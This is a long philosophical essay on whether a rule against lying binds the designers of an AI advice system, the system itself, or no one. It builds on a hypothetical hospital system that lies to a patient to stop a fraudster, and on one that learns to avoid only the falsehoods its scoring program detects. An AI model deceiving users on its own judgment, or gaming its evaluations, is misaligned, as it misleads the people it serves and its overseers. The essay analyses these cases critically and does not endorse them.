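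This is still a constraint by Portmore's definition, because it forbids telling one lie to prevent five comparable ones, five being far fewer than a thousand. But it is not absolute, since it would permit the lie if enough people stood to benefit. Huemer prefers moderate moral theories like this one, while Tarsney thinks that weighing breaches by their probability gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. That is a fair complaint from an absolutist, but designers of learning systems can't satisfy an absolute limit on lies without giving up the systems. The moderate rule is therefore probably the best available to them, though the figure of a thousand is open to dispute.

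### Whether the system's choice comes between

Someone who shoots a skier kills him herself. It is less clear that the designers themselves lied to Ruth, because the system chose what to tell her. If a hospital manager hires a receptionist who later lies to a patient, the manager may have been careless in hiring her, but he has not lied. If the system's choice is like the receptionist's in this respect, the designers only enabled the lie.

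That would weaken their duty. They would still have reason not to release systems that lie, as the manager has reason not to hire liars, but it would be a duty to limit someone else's lies. *Duty and Doubt* explains that, for deontologists, a person may not simply minimize breaches overall but "must attend to your own wrongdoing first and foremost." If the lie to Ruth is not the designers' own wrongdoing, this gives them no reason to avoid it at the price of the fraudster's five. They could compare a system that tells one protective lie with a system that stands by while a fraudster tells five, and choose the one that leads to fewer lies. (Whether the paradox of deontology returns when designers choose between systems that each lie to some extent is a separate question.)

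Thoma's view that such machines are proxies, extensions of the agency of the people they act for, supports the opposite answer. On this view, the system is more like a letter the designers sent than a person they hired. What it told Ruth counts as something they told her, so they can't treat it as someone else's concern. Robillard's dilemma about weapons leads to the same conclusion for machines that are not agents.

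But extending the designers' agency does not extend their knowledge, and nobody can lie by accident. At most they misled Ruth unintentionally, like a director who signs a letter without knowing that her clerk included a false statement.

The comparison with the receptionist has the same weakness as Sparrow's comparison with the parents of grown children. She can answer for her lie, but the system, by assumption, cannot answer for its own. The system's choice may still matter somewhat. A woman who sends a six-year-old to take a purse has stolen it herself, even though the child decided how to do it. But a mother whose child takes a purse unprompted has not stolen anything, even if she should have been watching. The designers of the hospital's system are more like this mother, because they neither told it to lie nor wanted it to.

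So the lie seems to fall somewhere between the designers' own act and another person's. The release rule applies in either case. If the system is an extension of the designers, the rule limits the risk that they themselves mislead patients, and they should need a large benefit to justify exceeding that limit. If they only enable the lie, the rule limits what they may enable, and a smaller benefit might justify exceeding it.

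### How far the designers' duties resemble "do not lie"

The design rule resembles it most. The rule concerns what the designers are trying to do, so they can always keep it, and it can be as strict as any rule about a person's own honesty. It forbids them to train a system to tell protective lies, even if those lies would save patients like Ruth from five frauds. It can also come to cover behavior that nobody planned. If the designers learn what happened to Ruth and keep the behavior because it protects patients, they have adopted it as their own.

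The release rule binds careful designers too, and they are blameless partly because they kept it. But it is more like a standard for drinking water than a rule of honesty, because it only limits lies to a tolerable level. Designers can obey it while fully expecting some patients to be deceived. Similarly, a friend who promised to lie to Ruth no more than once in a million conversations would be more honest than most people, but he would not have promised not to lie to her.

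Ruth would have that promise only under the outcome rule, which no designer could be sure of keeping. If the rule is still a duty, the designers breached it blamelessly and owe her an apology and the truth about her friends. If it is only something to hope for, the system deceived her but no one broke a rule.

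## Can the constraint bind the AI system itself?

No designer can promise Ruth that she will never hear a lie, because designers make decisions that cover about a million conversations at once. The system, however, produces each sentence as the conversation goes along, so it could leave out the false one. "Do not lie" is a rule for speakers, and in these conversations the system is the speaker. Developers already address rules to their models, as Anthropic does with its "hard constraints" for Claude. But addressing a rule to a system does not give it a duty to follow that rule.

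### Conformity, guidance and duty

A talking clock that keeps good time never says anything false, but it isn't following the rule "do not lie", because the rule has no effect on what it says. D'Alessandro counts an AI as morally aligned only if moral rules affect what it does, and calls this condition "Guidance". If the rules strongly oppose some behavior, the AI must be highly unlikely to choose it. A system that gave moral permissibility a weight of 0.2 and efficient use of resources a weight of 0.8 would not qualify.

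Training can produce both conformity and guidance, but they are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose one version of the hospital's system learned to avoid the falsehoods the scoring program could detect, while another learned to check whether a sentence is true before saying it. Both might pass the designers' 10,000 test conversations. The difference would appear when a patient asked about something the scoring program never covered, such as who has left a support group.

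Having a moral duty is different from being guided by a rule. The fraudster has a duty not to lie to Ruth, although no such rule guides him. A guide dog stops at every curb because it learned to, but it has no moral duty to stop. Training cannot create a duty directly. At most, it can give a system the abilities that a being needs before a moral rule binds it.

On the usual reading, a constraint against lying gives each agent the aim "that I do not lie." Training could give an AI system something that works like this aim. A system that followed it would have refused to lie to Ruth, even though the fraudster would then tell five lies, whereas a system that aimed at fewer lies overall would have lied to her. Designers could set up such cases to find out which kind of system they have.

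The aim can be a duty only if there is also an "I" whose acts are its own. If Thoma is right that machines without moral agency are proxies, the "I" in the rule would refer to the designers or the hospital, and the constraint would again bind them.

It is also unclear whether this "I" is a single conversation or the weights, which run many conversations at once. If a lie in one conversation prevented five in others, would the system be preventing its own lies or somebody else's? On the usual view, a constraint forbids the lie either way, so the system could follow the rule without settling the question. But we would need to settle it to say who owes Ruth an apology, because the conversation ended weeks ago and the weights still exist.

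### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004) take the most permissive view in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings by changing state, can change state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction," the set of features an observer chooses to consider. They define morality as a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

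Such an agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility. It can be accountable for an evil, in the limited sense of being its source, without being a fair target of blame. If the threshold allows no lies, the hospital's system became evil when it lied to Ruth. Calling the system evil is harmless, though it sounds strange, if the word means only that the system did something of the forbidden kind.

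Floridi and Sanders therefore explain how a machine could commit a breach, but not how it could have a duty to avoid one. A thing can fall short of a standard without having a duty to meet it, as a thermometer does when it reads two degrees too high. Their view also lets animals be moral agents, so a cat that kills a songbird could be evil under a suitable threshold, yet few people think the cat broke a rule that bound it.

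*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that users and designers consider a system at different levels. The advice system seems to Ruth to adapt as she talks, but its designers know that its weights stay fixed. The paper argues that if using an agent cannot modify the table that controls it, the agent is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for its behavior.

But fixed weights seem a poor reason to deny moral agency. A woman who can no longer form lasting memories can still lie and know that she shouldn't. Also, "full responsibility" can't mean blame if the designers took due care. Brey (2014) avoids the dispute by treating artifacts as "moral factors," things that have moral implications but need not be agents. He expects that even future robots that can deliberate morally will lack important features of human agents.

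### Holding a machine responsible

Sparrow would exclude present machines because nobody can punish them in the sense he requires. Tigard gives more weight to how people respond to machines. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* leaves open whether holding people responsible comes before their being responsible. It grants that on the "natural" picture only fully functioning adult humans have moral agency, but argues that our attitudes and practices can often adapt to AI. For example, a machine could undergo the consequences of a punishment without experiencing them as suffering.

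Champagne (2021) replies in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* that being responsible takes more than being held responsible by others. If officials in China arrested a tourist as a spy, and a billion people saw the story on television and blamed her, their blame wouldn't make her a spy, and she still wouldn't know where the secret briefcase is. This is a weak objection to Strawson's followers, who already require blame to be fitting.

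Champagne also describes a woman who worked as a nurse in Quebec for 20 years before officials found no evidence that she had a nursing degree. People cared whether she was a real nurse, however well she had done the job, and Champagne expects them to care in the same way about real responsibility. But the woman lacked a qualification that only an institution can confer, so the example suggests that some real statuses depend on what people recognize. It also suggests that a duty can exist without that recognition, because even without a degree she had a duty to give her patients the right drugs, given that she understood what the wrong ones could do.

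Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, answers that responsibility lies mainly in the practices of communities, which now include artificial agents, but again denies that AI can have the kind of responsibility we ascribe to one another. The two philosophers therefore disagree little about Ruth's case, since neither gives her a reason to think the system owed her the truth.

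### Reasons of its own

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) argues that ethics could bind a machine from within. The argument draws on Kant and starts from the difference between action and mere behavior. A hiccup is mere behavior because it has causes but no reasons, while holding your breath to stop the hiccups has both and is therefore an action. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, which requires that you could still act on them if everyone with the same reasons did the same. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies. The argument doesn't depend on being human, so it would apply to any machine that acts for reasons.

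The test allows some lies. The people protecting Anne Frank told the police they didn't know where she was to avoid giving her away. They could have achieved that even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them. The lie to Ruth is harder to judge. If advice systems lied whenever a warning wouldn't work, patients might stop believing them, but such cases might be so rare that trust would survive.

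Their second principle gives a clearer answer. It forbids an agent to choose a plan that it must rationally believe will interfere with someone else's plan. Plans have conditions built in, so pulling a man out of the path of a car he hasn't seen does not interfere with his plan, which was to cross only if the road was clear. The lie also did not interfere with Ruth's plan to help a charity, since the man did not come from one. But it did interfere with any plan she had to go through treatment with her friends. If the system could foresee that, it should not have lied.

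Hooker and Kim conclude that a truly autonomous action cannot be unethical. This seems too strong, because a fraudster has clear reasons for lying, and his lies are not involuntary. Hooker and Kim could answer that he is an agent because he can act on coherent reasons, and that he morally ought to use this ability. The constraint would then bind a machine only if the machine also had this ability.

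In Hooker and Kim's view, a neural network's output is a cause of what a robot does, not a reason for it, so to act for reasons the robot would also have to produce reasons and test them. Today's chatbots can write out reasons, but this helps only if those reasons shape the answer. Champagne warns that the parts of a machine that explain its actions may not be the parts that produce them. For machines that are not yet autonomous, Hooker and Kim would apply the principles to the human designer.

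*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) describes a further difficulty for designers who try to build such a machine. A moral agent must have states such as beliefs and aims, respond to moral reasons, and be autonomous, though it need not be conscious. Artificial systems can in principle respond to moral reasons, but many do so by deferring to people's moral judgments, which means they are not autonomous. Training the hospital's system harder to obey "do not lie" might make it more reliable without making it more autonomous.

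Children also get their values from other people, so the source of an AI system's values can't settle whether a moral constraint binds it. Whether the child can later question what she learned seems to matter more. Gudmunsen thinks the best route to artificial moral agents is to let them evolve, but designers would then have even less control over what the machines came to value.

### Duties without blame

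A quicker way to deny that the system has duties is to claim that only things people could fairly blame have duties. A nurse with an excuse is not a counterexample, because people could fairly blame her on another occasion. Young children are a better test, because it is never fair to blame them fully.

A two-year-old who denies eating the cake hardly has a duty to tell the truth, but a seven-year-old seems to have one. She knows that her father will believe her and would mind being misled, and she can tell the truth for that reason. It would still be unfair to resent or punish her as one would an adult. So duties seem to begin once a child can understand a moral reason and act on it, which happens before she is fully blameworthy.

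Sparrow's middle zone between tools and persons, which includes child soldiers, supports the same conclusion. A twelve-year-old soldier who shoots a prisoner may not be fit for punishment, but he still ought not to have done it. One could reply that he is a little to blame and that his duty is correspondingly weak. That may be right, but the reply then rules out duties only for machines that cannot respond to moral reasons at all, rather than for every machine that nobody can punish.

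The ability to respond to moral reasons may also be limited to one area. The Gradient compares future military robots with AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human but can't play chess. Such a robot might recognize who is a noncombatant and why that matters, while understanding little else about morality. Similarly, an advice system might understand honesty well enough to have duties of honesty and no others.

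The hospital's system probably lacks even these. It can presumably explain why lying to patients is wrong, but so could a system that had learned only what people tend to write about lying. It would be better evidence if that reason changed what the system tells patients when nothing else, such as a high score in training, favored the same answer. Even the lie to Ruth may be slight evidence that the system responds to moral reasons, because protecting her from fraud is a moral reason. But if training rewarded reassuring answers, that would explain the lie just as well.

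### How people rate the machine's responsibility

People may already treat machines as responsible, whatever philosophers think. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) analyzed the responses of 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten flights on which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared on the screen. One group could choose from all six, while for the others a simulated AI grayed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for the crash.

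People with a single option felt less responsible than people in the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. In all four groups, participants held the AI and its developers equally responsible. Ratings of the developers' responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The abstract reports the same for the AI, but the detailed results show a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

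Faas and colleagues infer that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, contrary to most theories of moral agency. The answers are weak evidence for this, because participants rated the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone," and people could also agree that a storm was responsible for a crash. The survey asked about blame and punishment only for the participant, not for the AI. The question also concerned a crash that had already happened, so the answers don't show who has a duty to prevent the next one.

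The last flight is another reason for caution. People who had a choice felt more responsible for the crash than people who had none, even though no available action would have prevented it. Their ratings therefore reflected how much control they seemed to have, which was more than they really had.

In an earlier experiment by Kahn and colleagues, which The Gradient describes, participants had to find seven objects to win a game. The experimenters arranged it so that everyone found more than seven, but a robot, Robovie, insisted that they had found only five. Afterward, 65% of participants thought Robovie at least somewhat accountable for this false claim, while none thought a vending machine accountable at all. Most participants (71%) believed that the robot was operating on its own, but the experimenters had planned the false claim and were controlling the robot from another room.

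### Duties in law

A legislature could give AI systems legal duties without first deciding whether they have moral ones. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Law-Following AI* that the law currently addresses its commands to human beings. It regulates even companies through the people who act for them, and an animal cannot break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose a broad range of duties on AI agents and also require people to design agents that rigorously obey those duties.

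The concern is greatest in government. An official might refuse an illegal order, but an AI agent built only for loyalty would carry it out. Threatening to sue afterward is a weak safeguard because legal immunity often protects the state and its officials.

In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) argues that giving AI agents real legal duties would work better than leaving the law as it is and treating an AI as breaking it whenever a human who did the same thing would. AI agents may soon do things that no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The comparison with a human also fails for any law written only for AI, because no human could break it.

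O'Keefe would let the law give AI agents duties without rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this status the proposal's central innovation and looks to Spanish law for an analogue. The objection that it is unfair to impose duties on something without rights is serious if the system has interests. If it has none, there is nobody to treat unfairly, and the law is only using the language of duty to set a standard for a machine.

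*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* goes further and treats personhood itself as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical purposes. A community could make an AI system liable to sanctions without deciding whether it is conscious. The precedent is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. The main concern is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent then harmed someone, a court could seize its money or shut down its software.

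O'Keefe and colleagues interpret such cases differently. They hold that proceedings against a thing are really about people's legal relations to it. That seems right about ships, since seizing one puts pressure on its owner and nobody thinks the ship has failed in a duty. Seizing the ownerless agent's money would compensate the victim, which is reason enough to do it. It would also deter the agent only if the prospect of losing money affects what the agent does, so even someone who cares only about practical results has to ask what the system can respond to.

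### Rules and safety

A system could follow a moral rule perfectly and still be dangerous. If Ruth's friends had given the hospital their phone numbers, the system could have passed all five to the fraudster without saying anything false. More rules would deal with that case, but D'Alessandro doubts that they would make advanced AI safe in general. Moral behavior and safe behavior can each exist without the other. An abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few thick-skinned researchers is safe but not moral. An AI that follows a respectable moral theory may be unsafe if the theory sometimes recommends terrible harm.

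D'Alessandro argues that standard versions of deontology could create risks of their own, even though deontology looks like a good safeguard because it usually forbids harming people. This includes moderate versions, whose constraints have exceptions. Suppose the hospital's system is allowed to lie if the lie spares at least a thousand people a comparable harm. If it wrongly concluded that a treatment was deadly, it might lie to every patient on the ward to stop them from taking it, and do damage while following its rule.

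Before trusting such a system with large decisions, we would also need to be sure of four things: that the rules are correct, that training has instilled them, that the system applies them properly, and that it at least approximates the right answer when it can't apply them directly. If we were 90% confident of each, and they were independent, we could be only about 66% confident of them all. D'Alessandro therefore puts safety first when the risk is catastrophic, partly because extinction, unlike most safety measures, is irreversible. He does not conclude that teaching AI systems morality is pointless.

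### Whether the designers keep their duty

Even if the hospital's system had a duty not to lie, its designers would still have duties of their own, because one party's duty doesn't remove another's. A driver has a duty to brake for pedestrians, and her mechanic has a duty to fit brakes that work. Similarly, the system would have a duty not to lie to Ruth, and the designers would have a duty not to train it to lie and not to release it if the risk of lies was too high.

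The legal proposal combines the two kinds of duty in this way, and the machine's duty could even make it easier to hold people liable. O'Keefe points out that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was wrongful. To apply that rule to an AI agent and the company it works for, a court would first have to find that the agent had breached a duty of its own.

The designers might have to do less if their system were a moral agent, responsible for its own lies as a receptionist is for hers. A manager doesn't have to check everything an honest receptionist says. But that is largely because she is reliable, and designers could check any equally reliable system just as little, whether or not it was a moral agent. The system's duty not to lie also wouldn't excuse designers who had rewarded it for lying. A manager who pays his receptionist a bonus for every patient she reassures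 is partly to blame for the falsehoods she tells, even though she had a duty not to tell them.

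## What follows if the constraint binds no one?

A rock that falls from a cliff and kills a hiker breaks no rule, though the death is bad and perhaps a ranger should have put up a net. A lie that a machine has learned to tell could be similar. Suppose the hospital's system cannot have duties because it doesn't respond to moral reasons, and "do not lie" doesn't apply to the designers because the lie was not their act. Their duty not to release a system that is too risky is a different rule. The lie to Ruth would then be a breach that nobody committed.

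A constraint against lying works by forbidding someone to lie, even when one lie would prevent five others. If the constraint binds no one here, only agent-neutral reasons to reduce harm remain, and they favor the lie because one deception is better than five equally grave ones.

A technician who had no part in building the system might happen to see its false reply just before Ruth does. If the technician blocks it, Ruth will pass on the phone numbers and the fraudster will deceive five people. If the reply is like a falling rock, the technician should let it through, just as a ranger should leave a rock alone if it is about to kill one hiker but will also block a landslide that would kill five.

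### Constraints based on the agent or the victim

One might object that it makes no difference to Ruth whether a clerk or a machine deceives her for the sake of others. If the constraint exists to protect her, it should cover both. Whether it covers both depends on what constraints are based on.

Bruns's *The Paradox of Deontology* (2021) describes an agent-centered approach, on which people should make sure their own conduct is moral before they attend to anything else. A system that isn't a moral agent has no moral conduct of its own, so the constraint doesn't apply to it. The constraint also doesn't require the technician to block the reply, since she won't have lied either way. But by the same reasoning, she needn't stop a clerk from telling Ruth the same lie, which is harder to accept. Richard Yetter Chappell illustrates the problem in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* with a case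 in which someone is about to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. He imagines a bystander who believes in agent-relative constraints, so thinks the push would be wrong, but shouts "Push!" anyway.

*Agent-neutral deontology* (Dougherty 2011) offers a rule that avoids this. In its example, the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. On the usual view, each person should ensure that she does not kill to prevent more killings by others. Dougherty suggests that each person should ensure that no one kills to prevent more killings by others. A bystander then has the same reason to oppose the killing as you do, and your refusal no longer looks like a wish to keep your own hands clean. Under a similar rule about lies, the technician should stop the clerk. She still has no reason to stop the machine if it isn't an agent, because the rule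 covers only agents.

Hammerton (2017), in *Is Agent-Neutral Deontology Possible?*, doubts that Dougherty's rule works even for people. Suppose Tom and Mary are each about to kill someone to prevent more killings, and you can stop them only by doing the same yourself. If the rule requires you to minimize such killings, you must kill, so it isn't a constraint. If it requires you above all not to kill, it is agent-relative.

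Hammerton also considers a repaired rule that requires everyone to prevent a killing if its absence would help explain why the other killings happened. This rule forbids you to kill in the case of Tom and Mary. But suppose you and Ethel share a car, and you know that whichever of you gets to the keys first tomorrow will use it to kill Joe. Tonight you must choose where to leave the keys. Neither killing would explain the absence of the other in the required way, so the rule gives you no guidance. Hammerton thinks a deontologist must tell you to make sure you aren't the killer.

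The repaired rule is the easiest to extend to machines. If the system hadn't lied, the absence of the lie would help explain why the fraudster reached the five. So if lies by machines counted, the technician would have to block the lie. But the falling rock is related to the landslide in the same way, and it would be absurd to tell the ranger to stop the rock and let five people die. Something else would have to distinguish a machine's lie from the rock's fall.

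Chappell argues in an earlier post, *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020), that if it is wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings, then, on plausible assumptions, we should prefer the five killings to the one that would prevent them. This preference is odd, because one gratuitous killing is surely better than five. Chappell says deontologists must think that killing someone as a means is a special kind of killing, in which agency plays a crucial role. If the system has no agency, its lie is not special, and the technician should prefer that lie to the five frauds.

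A defender of the constraint could object that the system is not much like a rock. The rock only happens to block the landslide, but the system may have produced its reply because the reply would stop Ruth. In that case, deceiving her was a means to stopping her. But a plover that fakes a broken wing to lure a hiker away from its nest also uses deception as a means, and nobody thinks the bird has wronged him.

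Accounts based on the victim look more promising for Ruth. Frances Kamm, whose work Bruns develops, grounds constraints in the status of persons as inviolable. If a clerk could permissibly lie to Ruth to prevent five other lies, everyone would have a lower status, including the five. But if the fraudster lies to the five, their status stays the same, because he has no right to lie to them. Bruns's own version, the hyperinviolability account, gives a person's moral standing priority over what might happen to her.

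Even this account does not protect Ruth from a machine. Her standing depends on what others may do to her, so a falling rock can hurt her badly without affecting it, and so can a lie that no agent told. This would change if the hospital adopted a policy of letting its system deceive patients whenever this protected enough other people. The hospital's managers would then be treating Ruth as someone they may use, which inviolability rules out.

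*Constraints, you, and your victims* (Steuwer 2023) bases constraints on the relation between an agent and her would-be victims. Steuwer argues that this explains why you may not violate one person's right even to keep yourself from violating several other people's, and that it doesn't make morality excessively self-concerned. If the system is not an agent, it has no such relation to Ruth. The hospital might, however, since it offered her the system and she asked it for advice. On Steuwer's account, the constraint would bind no one only if the hospital was not speaking to her through the system.

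### Innocent threats

The lie might have violated Ruth's rights even if no constraint forbade it. Philosophers have debated a similar question about innocent threats, people who endanger others through no fault of their own. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that a villain pushes a man off a cliff while you are sunbathing below. The man will crush you to death but survive. You can save yourself by moving an awning, which will send him to his death. Thomson thinks you may do this because he would otherwise violate your right not to be killed, even though he is not at fault and cannot stop himself.

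Michael Otsuka disagrees in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994). He argues that the man has no more control over his fall than a stone would, and a stone cannot violate anyone's rights. He concludes that killing the man is no easier to justify than killing a bystander to save yourself.

If Otsuka is right, a machine without moral agency did not violate Ruth's rights either. Thomson's view does not make the lie a violation by the machine, even though it requires neither fault nor control. The falling man is still a person, who can have duties to others. A right against someone is normally matched by that person's duty, so Ruth can have a right that her nurse not deceive her. If the system cannot have duties, it has no duty to match a right against it.

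The two answers matter more for the designers. If the system's words count as theirs, Thomson's view implies that they could have violated Ruth's right even though they took due care. Otsuka's argument is harder to apply to them because, unlike a man whom a villain pushed off a cliff, they chose to release the system and knew that it might lie.

The debate about innocent threats is difficult because saving yourself means killing an innocent man. Switching off the advice system deprives patients of some help but doesn't kill anyone, so the hospital can stop it without first showing that it violates rights. What Ruth may demand afterward is more important here. Lewinsohn (2024), in *'I didn't know it was you'*, notes that our moral and legal practices give special privileges, powers and entitlements to the victims of wrongful conduct. For example, a victim can usually demand an apology and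 decide whether to forgive. If nobody acted wrongly, Ruth seems to have no such standing. The staff should still tell her the truth about her friends, but only for the same reason they should correct any patient's harmful mistake. That seems too little, since the hospital's own system caused the mistake and the hospital therefore seems to owe her an explanation too.

### Whether an empty place would be bad

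If the constraint binds no one, Ruth loses a complaint. There may also be wider drawbacks if nobody is responsible for what machines do. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts this. He says a gap exists when nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does and the system's autonomy is the reason. He argues that gaps cannot plausibly arise where people were careless or malicious.

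Believers in responsibility gaps therefore need to describe behavior that would be blameworthy with a conventional machine but is blameless with an autonomous one, and Königs thinks they have not done so. Careful testing that misses a fault doesn't qualify, because it would excuse the maker of a conventional machine too.

A common worry is that people will take less care if they can't be responsible for the results. Königs separates three incentives that might disappear: blame, a moral duty to pay for damage, and punishment. He replies that all three remain for careless people, because responsibility gaps excuse only those who took care. But his reply covers only the incentives that people could justly face. In practice, the contractor holds most of the evidence about its own testing. If outsiders can't tell a careful contractor from a careless one, a careless one may escape blame by claiming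 that the fault was unforeseeable.

Königs also answers Sparrow's claim that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for the deaths. The usual principles require armies to attack only military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and use the least harmful means available. An army can meet or violate these standards whether or not anyone is responsible for what its weapons do. A hospital could also fail a standard of honesty without anyone being to blame. This weakens the link between rules and blame, but it is not yet a case of a rule that binds no one, because people still have to program and deploy the weapons.

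Sparrow's deeper point is about respect. Königs treats it mainly as a concern about what armies express when they kill with such weapons, which he thinks matters little next to saving even one life. A government could also show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute of silence. This is a good reply if respect is only a message. But Sparrow also thinks the relatives of those killed are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and they can't learn that from a monument. Kiener's strict answerability could meet part of this demand without blaming anyone. If nobody owes the relatives even an answer, Sparrow's objection is much stronger, at least for killing.

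Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This seems to be mostly a disagreement about words. Königs grants in a note that one could define gaps as problematic, and says he would then deny that they exist.

### The desire to punish someone

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher calls the mismatch between people's desire to punish someone and the lack of anyone who deserves it a "retribution gap". He cites evidence that people readily see agents behind events, will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and match punishments to how blameworthy they think the offender is. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for culprits among the robots and their makers. Danaher thinks that often neither will deserve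 retributive blame, which he believes requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence.

Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer need not mind that no one is punished, because no one who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher worries that people who want someone punished might find scapegoats, or lose trust in a legal system that punishes no one. He discusses the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of what they were doing. Courts could treat the makers of robots just as harshly.

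Machines could become scapegoats too. Danaher describes one study in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous, and another in which people held robots more responsible when the robots looked more human. He worries that companies could design machines to attract blame that their makers deserve. The contractor could give the hospital's system a friendly face and have it apologize to Ruth for "my mistake." She might forgive it and never ask who chose the scoring program.

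Danaher also sees an opportunity in the retribution gap. If people often find nobody to punish, they may become more willing to listen to those who want to replace retribution with preventing harm. That would be a gain if it led hospitals to look for the causes of false statements before looking for culprits, though it gives nobody a reason to create gaps on purpose.

### Reasons to welcome some gaps

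Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. He starts from choices in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves a moral stain. A doctor, for example, may be able to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that the answer is easy, by handing the decision to someone else, or by deciding and living with it. Handing the decision to another person only moves the burden. Using a machine may reduce it, but only if we accept that sometimes no one is responsible for the result.

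Danaher does not say that such gaps are always good. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, reports his example of the people who screen disturbing material for online platforms. A program that did the work equally well would spare them much distress. The review also lists drawbacks of delegation, including bad decisions by an inept substitute and the loss of people's own ability to decide. A clerk who had to choose between deceiving Ruth and letting the fraudster reach five people might be glad to leave the choice to a machine. But Ruth would still hear a lie, and she would have nobody to argue with about it.

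Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, find a reason to welcome gaps even when the choice is easy. Suppose a government must choose between human officials and an AI system to process applications for financial aid, and both would make equally many errors of the same kinds. Each error denies someone money that she is owed. With human officials, some people will also become responsible for wrongdoing, which is bad for them because it can lead to punishment and guilt. Munch and colleagues argue that it is also bad for them in itself. If you hear that your daughter Anna and another girl, Dora, are in the hospital after a fight that one of them wrongly started, they say, you should hope that it wasn't Anna, even if nobody will ever find out.

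They claim only that this is one reason in favor of the AI system, which other reasons may outweigh. Even that claim depends on their assumption that the gap exists. They accept that a government that chooses the system seems at least partly responsible for what the system does, but they set the problem aside. It matters in their own example, because a parent would be less relieved to hear that Anna had stayed at home if she had sent a robot to start the fight.

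A more radical view is that AI responsibility gaps are nothing special because nobody ever deserves blame in the way people suppose. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) borrows this critical attitude from skeptics about free will but doesn't adopt their theory that moral responsibility is incompatible with how the world works. Gogoshin criticizes "basic desert," the idea that a wrongdoer deserves blame just because she knowingly did wrong, and not because blaming her has good effects. Gogoshin argues that the practice of blame is deeply flawed, and that AI doesn't threaten what matters about it, such as encouraging people to behave responsibly.

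Königs would not call this a responsibility gap, because the machine's autonomy has nothing to do with it. But it is a problem for the claim that a rule can bind only those who could be responsible for breaking it. If responsibility means basic desert, and nobody ever has it, then the rule against lying doesn't bind the fraudster either, which few skeptics would accept. Gogoshin points out that the usual arguments against free will don't undermine forward-looking kinds of responsibility, which concern future conduct. A skeptic can therefore still ask the hospital's designers to prevent lies, and can say that the fraudster should stop lying.

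### The decision to release the system

The main weakness of the comparison with a falling rock is that someone decides to release the system, while nobody decides to release a rockfall. If a road crew's blasting had loosened the rock, people would ask what the crew knew.

Suppose the contractor finds out that its system sometimes tells lies like the one to Ruth, calculates that each lie prevents five frauds, and keeps the system running for that reason. If the constraint bound no one, this would be a good decision. Yet the contractor could not have told a clerk to lie to Ruth for the same purpose, or trained the system to do so. It would be strange if it could get around the rule by training a system for something else, waiting for useful lies to appear and then letting them continue. Similarly, a newspaper editor who must not print lies can't have a machine generate random sentences and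 publish the false one that suits her, because she chose it even though she didn't write it.

The technician's position could change in the same way. She is permitted to let the false reply through if she is only a bystander. But suppose the hospital hires her to approve each reply before patients see it. Patients would then be relying on her approval, and approving a statement she knows to be false is very close to lying.

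So the claim that the constraint binds no one is hard to sustain when someone knows about a particular lie, or a pattern of lies, and lets it continue for the good it does. It is easier to sustain for lies that nobody wanted and nobody could identify in advance. If the designers expect about twelve lies a year, are trying to reduce them and cannot tell which conversations will contain them, then perhaps nobody breaks the rule "do not lie" when one of those lies reaches Ruth. Even then, someone has decided that twelve is few enough. If the hospital left that decision to another program, someone would still have decided to rely on that program.
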